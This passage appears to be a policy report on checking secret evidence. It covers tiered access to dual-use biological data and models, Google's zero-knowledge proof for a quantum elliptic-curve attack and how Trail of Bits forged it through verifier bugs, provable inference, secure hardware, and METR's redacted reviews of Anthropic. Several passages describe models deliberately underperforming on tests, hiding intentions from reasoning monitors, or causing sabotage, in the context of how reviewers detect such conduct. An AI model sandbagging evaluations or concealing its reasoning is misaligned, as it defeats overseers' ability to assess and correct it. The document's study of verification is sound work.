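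Carter and Butchello found that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in developing countries. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves because they fear losing funding over their research interests. Connor Leahy, the undergraduate who copied GPT-2, would probably have failed most such tests. OpenAI might have welcomed that, but the tests can also exclude talented amateurs who would spot mistakes.

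IBBIS could close or run out of money. The scheme allows another trusted organisation to take over, which is sensible for files that may stay dangerous for decades.

### Grading data and models in advance

Microsoft and IBBIS designed their tiers for one finished study. Several proposals from 2026 would grade biological data or AI models by type, so that each team wouldn't have to invent its own scheme.

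Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels for biological AI models. They mainly argue that a developer can safely let more people use a model if it runs the model on its own computers and lets users send requests. The developer can then watch for suspicious use, which it can't do once someone has downloaded a copy.

| Risk | Example | Who could download the full model | Who could send it requests |
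|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiments | People with a checked identity and affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy | The same people, if they have a reason to use it | People with a checked identity and affiliation |
| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same people, if a specific project requires it | The same people, if they have a reason to use it |

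The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. Withholding one study's data achieves less if other people are giving away tools with similar abilities.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would instead restrict some of the data used to train such models. They propose five levels, with the vast majority of biological data at level 0, which has no restrictions. Level 4 would cover data that could teach a model how to make a potential pandemic virus more contagious, deadlier or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. The controls would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach, which Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares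 to the way hospitals protect sensitive health records.

Some evidence suggests that restricting data works. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain virus data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, it got better at predicting their sequences. So leaving data out limits a model, but anyone with the data can undo the limit. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that a model might also learn dangerous skills from large amounts of less sensitive data, in which case they would have to redraw the levels.

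*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that restricting virus data could slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps once everyone agrees there is an outbreak, but scientists may need the data most in the weeks before then.

One useful idea for the toxin study is a secure research environment, where approved scientists send their programs to the data and only checked results come out. OpenSAFELY in England already does this with health records. A company could run its screening software on Microsoft's withheld sequences and get its score without holding the sequences. This would be safer than giving approved users the files, and it might let IBBIS approve people it trusts less.

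*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a similar combination for biological AI, based on how banks deal with money laundering. A bank checks a new customer's identity, then watches the account for suspicious activity. Either check alone is weak, because an honest customer can turn dishonest and a suspicious payment is hard to pursue if nobody knows who made it. IBBIS can check identities, but it can't easily watch what people do with files on their own computers.

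Encryption also lets people use dangerous information without showing it to anyone. The MIT Media Lab launched a screening project in 2019 that compares DNA orders with a database of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted. Customers keep their designs private, and nobody can use the database as a guide to making weapons.

A shared platform could spread the cost of these systems across many studies. EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, proposes federal infrastructure for managing access to biological data. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government.

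### Would it work for AI training methods?

Microsoft had little commercial reason to keep the toxin data secret, but the owner of a valuable training method has a lot to lose by sharing it, and many of the people best able to judge the method work for competitors or might do so next year. IBBIS mainly has to check whether an applicant is a genuine scientist, while an intermediary for training methods would have to turn away many applicants who pass that test.

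Trade secrets would also be harder to declassify, because a company may want to protect one for as long as it makes money, whereas the danger from the toxin data should shrink as screening improves. The company and the intermediary could agree on a release date at the start. Outsiders had a rival to AlphaFold 3 within about four months, so a delay of a year or two would often cover most of the time when secrecy is valuable.

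Developers already tier access for commercial reasons, as DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. Carter and Butchello note that biosecurity is often just one of several considerations in decisions about access. An intermediary that holds an AI company's secrets should therefore be able to reject a safety justification when the company's real motive is profit.

Tiered access would work better for the evidence behind a safety claim than for the method itself. In the invented example of a training method that made a model less deceptive, an intermediary could give approved reviewers the test questions and graded answers. Reviewers who needed to know whether the method caused the improvement could run small experiments with it in a secure environment, if somebody paid for the computing. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that existing secure environments have not handled large-scale AI training, so repeating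 the full result would be much harder.

A grant reviewer or investor might still have no time to apply for access, or might not understand the files. IBBIS decides who may see the toxin evidence but does not judge whether the paper's conclusions are right. A short public verdict from an expert who had seen all the files, like the independent statements that STREAM accepts, would be more useful to these readers than the right to apply.

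## Proof without publication: Google's 2026 quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography

Tiered access works only if somebody can decide whom to trust with the secret. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI tried to let anyone check a claim without seeing the secret. It announced that a much smaller quantum computer than expected could break a widely used form of encryption. It withheld the design of the attack and published a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

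### What Google claimed

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. It uses points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. A user picks a secret number *k*, adds *k* copies of a standard starting point and publishes the result. An ordinary computer can do this quickly but has no practical way to work backwards from the result to *k*. A large enough quantum computer could find *k* using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one yet.

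The computing resources needed for such an attack depend mainly on how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it uses. Logical qubits are the computer's error-corrected units of memory, each made from hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are operations that flip one bit only if two others are both 1. They are demanding to run on quantum hardware and account for most of the running time. The full list of operations is called a circuit.

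In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two circuits for breaking the keys that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a key in about nine minutes if it did half the calculation in advance. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to steal a payment before it is recorded.

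Google had published its earlier circuits of this kind in full. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, met resistance when he planned to do so again. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that powerful quantum computers could conceivably exist within years, and that some companies might not have replaced their encryption by then. Waiting for a fix before publishing, as the toxin team did, would have meant waiting years.

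Defenders still needed the estimates, because people who think an attack is far off have little reason to hurry. Google also worried that unsupported claims could panic cryptocurrency owners, so it wanted to publish evidence along with the figures. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to disclose such findings in the same way.

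### How the proof works

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a simple example of a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose a program adds two secret numbers and prints the total. A zero-knowledge proof can show that somebody ran the program and got 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit, and the program was a simulator that tested it.

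Google proved a claim about a single point addition, the step that the attack repeats most and that costs the most.

1. Google gave the secret circuit to a checking program whose code is public. The program calculated and published the circuit's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file.
2. The program fed the circuit into a random-number generator, which produced 9,024 test inputs.
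3. The program simulated the circuit on every input and compared the result with the right answer. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but Google used a restricted type that they can.
4. The program counted the qubits, the operations and the average number of Toffoli gates, and would have stopped with an error if any count had exceeded Google's stated limit.
5. A tool called SP1 recorded the state of a simulated processor after each instruction. It proved in blocks of about four million instructions that each state followed correctly from the one before, then compressed everything into a final proof of a few hundred bytes.

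Anyone can verify the final proof without the circuit. It covers these limits:

| | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates, on average | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Operations of all kinds | 17 million | 17 million |
| Wrong answers in 9,024 tests | 0 | 0 |

A reader can calculate the gates and qubits needed for the whole attack from these figures. The attack takes 28 point additions, and each also needs 3 × 2<sup>16</sup> = 196,608 Toffoli gates to look up numbers in a table. With the first circuit, the total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, below the 90 million that Google announced. With the second, it is about 64 million. The lookups also add 16 qubits, for totals of 1,191 and 1,441.

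The program chose test inputs that depended on the circuit, so Google could learn them only after finishing the circuit, and any change to the circuit would have produced new inputs. If Google had picked the inputs itself, it could have picked easy ones, and if it had used a fixed public list, it could have built a circuit that worked only on that list.

### What 9,024 correct answers show

A circuit that gives wrong answers on a fraction *f* of inputs will pass *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *n* = 9,024, the results are:

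| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing | Average number of attempts before a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 × 10<sup>−40</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>39</sup> |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | About 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.41 | 2 or 3 |

The last column matters because a cheat can try more than once. Adding two operations that cancel each other out changes the circuit's hash but not its behaviour, and so produces 9,024 new inputs. By repeating this, a cheat could hide an error rate of 0.1% fairly easily, but hiding 1% would take far more computing than anyone has. Babbush and colleagues therefore claim only that their circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs.

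That is accurate enough for a thief, who could rerun a failed attack. If errors built up at the full 1% rate over 28 additions, they might spoil roughly a quarter of the attempts.

The proof doesn't cover Google's estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware that readers have to judge as they would in any other paper. The proof also revealed a little about the method, including that the attack adds points in batches with the help of tables, but recent published designs did the same. Babbush and colleagues also point out that the final proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so somebody with a large quantum computer could forge it.

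### The forgery

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that passed Google's verification. The proof appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Such a circuit is impossible because adding points on a curve involves multiplication, which the other gates can't do.

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found two exploitable bugs in the checking program. The program never checked that each operation's code number was valid, so Ryan could choose an invalid number that made it perform a Toffoli gate but skip the line that counted it. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

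The program also let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, which erased whatever the qubit held. A real quantum circuit of this kind has to be reversible, so it needs extra qubits to store information that Ryan could delete. Even so, Ryan's first working version used 1,288 qubits, and Ryan needed a division method that used fewer qubits to beat Google's lower figure.

Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims still held. The fault arose partly because Google had turned off some of the programming language's safety checks, presumably to reduce the computation needed to generate the proof.

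Any expert would have known that zero Toffoli gates was impossible. But Ryan could have chosen almost any figure, and a forged claim of 1.9 million gates would have looked like good research. The cryptography correctly showed that somebody had run Google's program and got this result, but the program was faulty. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. A grant reviewer who received such a proof would therefore need a security auditor as well as a specialist in the subject.

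Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation. A developer who kept both the method and the checking program secret would be asking for nearly as much trust as one who offered no proof.

### The circuits come out anyway

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) and released the code. The circuits use slightly more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

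Others soon did better. In late May the company Eigen Labs had started ECDSA.Fail, an open contest to design the most efficient circuit. According to *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), more than 100 people took part using AI agents and made over 400 accepted improvements in about eight weeks.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
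| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest leader on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| The same circuit, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The contest leader had an easier task than Google's circuits, because its designers knew one of the two points in advance. The adapted version, which is the fairer comparison, still beat Google's circuits on both counts.

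The contest also shows that people do search for favourable tests. It used Google's method of choosing 9,024 inputs, and entrants tried harmless variations of their circuits until one passed. The contest's format allowed 2<sup>48</sup> variations, or about 281 trillion, and trying them all would be enough to hide an error rate of about 0.37%. On 100,000 fresh inputs, the adapted circuit gave wrong answers about 0.19% of the time. A circuit with that error rate would pass Google's test about once in 31 million attempts.

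In a companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) repaired some of the faults in a later design and found no errors on another 100,000 inputs, so the error rate is probably below about 0.003%. A reviewer who chooses fresh inputs after seeing the hash can get much stronger evidence than the automatic test provides, because the developer can't keep trying until a test goes well.

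### Did publishing the figures help?

Gidney had not expected the secret to last a year. Multiplication is the part of adding points that takes the most computation, and Google had already published the new multiplication method in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher worked out the secret from Google's earlier papers.

Gidney also thinks the announcement itself helped, because saying that you have a solution but won't share it attracts people to the problem. Gidney describes the contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. As a student, George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. Criminals and spies also learn from a proof whom to threaten. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

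Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, goes further, arguing that hiding a circuit while publishing its resource requirements is a contradiction in a field built on shared techniques. That seems too strong. Schrottenloher had both the target figures and the key technique, and nobody knows how long he would have needed with only one of them. Other researchers were also close. A Chinese group published a space-saving method for the same kind of calculation days after Google's announcement, almost certainly too soon to be a response to it.

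Besides a target, Google gave competitors a test method that let them score new circuits automatically. This suits AI agents, which can try thousands of changes and keep whatever works. A developer who publishes a proof in 2026 should expect other people's agents to start work on the same day.

Google could have revealed less by proving a looser limit. A limit of five million Toffoli gates per addition, or about 145 million for the whole attack, would still have been below the earlier design's 200 million. But defenders would have had a less accurate estimate of the danger, and informing them accurately was the reason for publishing anything.

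The failure probably did little harm, since nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. For those two months, defenders could act on the estimates, but other scientists had nothing to build on. By contrast, if an AI company announced a cheaper way to train models, its rivals would already own the computers needed to use it.

### Sealing a claim in advance

The hash that Google published is useful by itself. Cryptographers call it a commitment because it fixes the contents of a secret file without revealing them. If Google ever releases the circuit, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Google hasn't swapped in a better circuit.

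Sealed copies would have strengthened OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance, MIRI's research targets and Anthropic's forecast of AI-accelerated progress. A cryptographic commitment could replace them. The developer writes the forecast in a file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash. When the result is known, the developer releases the file so that readers can check it against the hash. Without the random number, a reader could guess the contents before the release. If the file held only a whole percentage from 0 to 100, the reader could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

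Commitments take almost no effort to make, but a developer can commit to ten different forecasts and later open only the correct one, or never open any. A numbered public register with a deadline for opening each entry would largely prevent both.

A commitment can also address the worry that a model has memorised a test. If the developer commits to the finished model on Monday and a reviewer writes new questions on Tuesday, the committed model can't have trained on those questions. The reviewer still needs to know that the model answering on Tuesday is the one the developer committed to.

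### Proving which model answered

In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a company commits to a model, then proves, without revealing the model's weights, that each response came from it.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

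- Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One Nvidia H100 chip can process about 110 tokens (words or word fragments) a second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds.
- Proving costs about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

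No company would pay 72 times as much for every reply, but a safety test involves far fewer replies. At 110 tokens a second, one chip could process 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 2.6 hours. A company could also prove a random sample of its ordinary replies. If it had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of them, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one, provided someone else chose the sample after the company had replied.

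FlashProve's standard proof covers less than those figures might suggest. Solberg (2026), who built a rival system, reports in *Sable* that the proof establishes only the single most likely next token. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply, but only against a looser standard. It doesn't check the random sampling usually used to pick between likely words, and it can't detect whether a company has cut a reply short.

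It also uses a version of the model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from one run to the next. This version's top choice of token differed from the usual model's about 7% of the time on one set of texts and 9% on another, so a reviewer who tested it would be testing a slightly different model from the one customers use.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers a complete reply, including the random choices, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. With a smaller model, the proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models that anyone can download. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge system that would work with the software that companies already use, without converting the model to whole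 numbers.

The forgery of Google's proof raises the concern that FlashProve's software has bugs too. Its developers wrote a second, slower verifier in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only the statements it should. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic still doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The program that generates the proofs has no such mathematical guarantee, and although a bug in it shouldn't fool a correct verifier, it could leak the weights.

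The most useful safety application may be showing that the model a company offers to customers is the one an outside evaluator tested, which evaluators can't currently confirm. If the company committed to the model before the test, later proofs could show that it was still using the same weights. Anthropic adds that such proofs could help verify whether companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

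None of this shows how a company trained the model. In the invented example of a method that cut deceptive answers from 12% to 4%, the developer could prove what both models answered but not that the method caused the difference. If proving a training run had the same overhead as FlashProve, proving a $100 million run would cost more than $7 billion.

### Secure hardware

A cheaper option is to run the test inside a chip that hides its contents from the person operating it. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey, lists such chips and zero-knowledge proofs as ways for customers to confirm they are getting the model they paid for.

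The developer loads an encrypted model, and the evaluator loads encrypted questions and a grading program. The chip calculates a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. This signed statement, called an attestation, shows both sides that only the agreed program is running. The program then releases the score without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer.

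Speed isn't much of an obstacle. In 2024 benchmarks, the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%. But anyone relying on secure hardware has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from machines with recent Intel processors. Anyone who has such a key can sign false statements.

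Who owns the building therefore matters a great deal. A developer who runs the test in its own data centre has the access and motive to tamper with the chips. If the evaluator hosts the test, the developer risks the theft of a model worth billions of dollars. A third company could host the machine while both parties monitor it using cameras and seals. This would cost more, but far less than a cryptographic proof of everything the model did.

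| Method | What it can show | Extra computing | What the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | That nobody has changed a file since a given date | Almost none | The hash function |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a public program gave a stated result on secret data | About 72 times for FlashProve | The cryptography, the program and the verifier |
| Secure hardware | The same | Often under 7% | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine |

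### Claims that no program can check

All three methods work best when everyone agrees on what would make a claim true. A program can add points on a curve and check the answer, but no program can check the claim that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe in the same way.

| Claim | What a program could check | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave 40 deceptive answers to 1,000 questions | The answers and the grader's scores | Whether the grader recognises deception |
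| Customers get the model that evaluators tested | The weights | Whether hidden instructions or missing safeguards change how it behaves |
| The model gives too little help with weapons to matter | Its score on a fixed test | Whether the test is hard enough, and how much help would matter |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | Very little | Nearly everything, including who might misuse the model and how well other defences would work |

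A developer can make the third claim easier to check by committing to a danger threshold beforehand, as STREAM recommends, and then proving that the score fell below it. Experts would still have to decide whether the threshold made sense and consider whether the model had hidden its abilities during the test, since the proof would be just as valid if the model had answered poorly on purpose.

Random testing also fits cryptography much better than it fits AI safety. Google's circuit has to work on almost any point, so random points are a fair test. People who want to misuse a model choose their requests deliberately and keep trying until one works, and someone with a good idea for getting round the safeguards might need only one attempt. A model that gave dangerous help in response to one request in a million would pass 9,024 random tests 99% of the time. Even three million random tests without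 a failure would show only that the rate was no higher than one in a million, with 95% confidence.

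## Inside reviewers and redacted reports: METR at Anthropic

No program can decide whether a model's risk is low, so somebody has to read the evidence and judge it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, has done this at Anthropic since 2025. Anthropic lets METR read documents that it keeps from the public, and METR publishes its opinion of them. In 14 months METR went from reading one draft report to having six people in Anthropic's offices. But its most important assessment so far relies largely on evidence that it isn't allowed to show others.

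### Commenting on the redactions

In August 2025 Anthropic sent a small team at METR a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team received both the full version and the planned public version. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential.

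METR considered four questions about the redactions:

1. What kind of material had Anthropic removed, and how much?
2. Did METR agree with the stated reasons?
3. Had Anthropic struck a reasonable balance between its own legitimate interests and the public's interest in openness?
4. Did any of the missing material affect METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that nothing else was missing. METR agreed that the details could help competitors and that publishing them would do little for safety or public understanding.

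METR asked for one improvement, which was to tell readers how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic kept the figures secret but added that it had shown METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better training methods. METR could not verify that estimate directly, so readers who trusted METR on this point were also trusting Anthropic.

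To reduce this problem, METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability and that the model had not deliberately done badly on tests. METR published the assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. It then planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers and compare their accounts. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR managed to interview only one person before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one volunteer is a very small sample.

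A follow-up question was much more useful. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. If a developer rewards or penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to hide those signs. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have caught this mistake because they never saw the original answer.

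An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication, and Anthropic made no changes to the review.

### Evidence left out without a mark

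Anthropic used a similar arrangement for its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) noted in its March review that it had received a version containing five passages that were missing from the public one.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but this did not make it more open. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Unlike a blacked-out paragraph, a one-sentence summary of a survey doesn't show readers that something is missing or roughly how much.

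In its review of that report, published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its main claims. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence for this, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

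One answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their jobs. If all 20 say no, the company can be 95% confident that at most 14% of its staff would say yes. If one of the 20 thinks the answer is yes, that limit rises to 22%. An employee who skips the question may be more likely than the others to have doubts about answering no. A reader who saw only the summary would not have known that anyone had skipped the question.

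METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported it automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was right to keep these judgements separate, because a reviewer who reported only that the risk was low would have hidden the weakness of the argument. METR also published its original review next to an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had gone wrong the first time.

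METR had less control over what it published in September 2026, when it drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's own report on the model. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version, but an outsider can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. Anthropic also supplied the main evidence, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR supplemented this with a few tests of its own over ten working days.

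### Eleven weeks inside

In its largest assessment of Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. The work came to roughly 28 weeks for one person. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

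Anthropic showed METR:

- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models
- measurements from pretraining and from reinforcement learning, with the computing power used for each
- figures on staff numbers and on how much employees used AI
- its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work
- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". But METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore worked like an auditor who reads a company's accounts and questions its staff but doesn't count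 the stock.

The information about unreleased models was particularly valuable because outsiders can usually date a model only by its public release. METR learned when each model, including one that Anthropic never released, became available to most employees. The newer internal models made it less plausible that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

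### About twice as fast

METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

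| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing the assumptions, particularly about how task difficulty is distributed. METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So anyone with only the index would find it hard to rule out that the pace had barely changed.

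METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later improvement look larger than it was.

Even if the pace has doubled, AI may not have caused all of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, with other factors contributing more in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was before.

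Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures for their own productivity, saying in informal emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher said people now tried many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. An engineer who can set up an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for the computers to run it, and most ideas may still fail.

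### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore opens by warning that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

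This was a much bigger restriction than METR had accepted earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In 2025, METR had examined Anthropic's reasons and found them good enough. This time, according to Brinsa, METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

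METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described elsewhere in the text any other redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions they can check. For example, the analysis behind the claim about benchmark scores is public, so a statistician can criticise it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This finding matters more for the future, but readers have to take METR's word for it because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

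Such a table is a good idea for anyone who has to publish a redacted report, because it takes almost no effort and rarely helps anyone copy the work. It can't always be complete, though. METR admitted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret. If a table listed "the results of replacing one stage of training with another", competitors would learn what to try.

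Seeing the missing evidence might not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Other experts who read it could easily disagree, as the American biosecurity board did over bird flu. A second evaluator with the same access could publish a separate verdict without disclosing any more to the public. If it also reached a figure near two, readers would have less need to trust METR alone.

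Outsiders can't tell how much the redactions have slowed Anthropic's competitors. Some of the redacted material may not need to stay hidden for long. About a month after METR's report, Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing a chart of its pretraining loss. METR had seen pretraining data, but neither METR nor Anthropic has said whether that curve was part of the redacted evidence. If it was, Anthropic decided within weeks that it was safe to publish. With a fixed date for reconsidering each redaction, such decisions would depend less on what a competitor happens to publish.

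### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how a public version can mislead readers without any obvious gap. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR later received the full version, and Brinsa compared the two versions' accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

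| | Public version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the speed-up | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Just below 2 |
| Uncertainty | The wording suggested little doubt that it was below 2 | More likely too high than too low, but "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2 |

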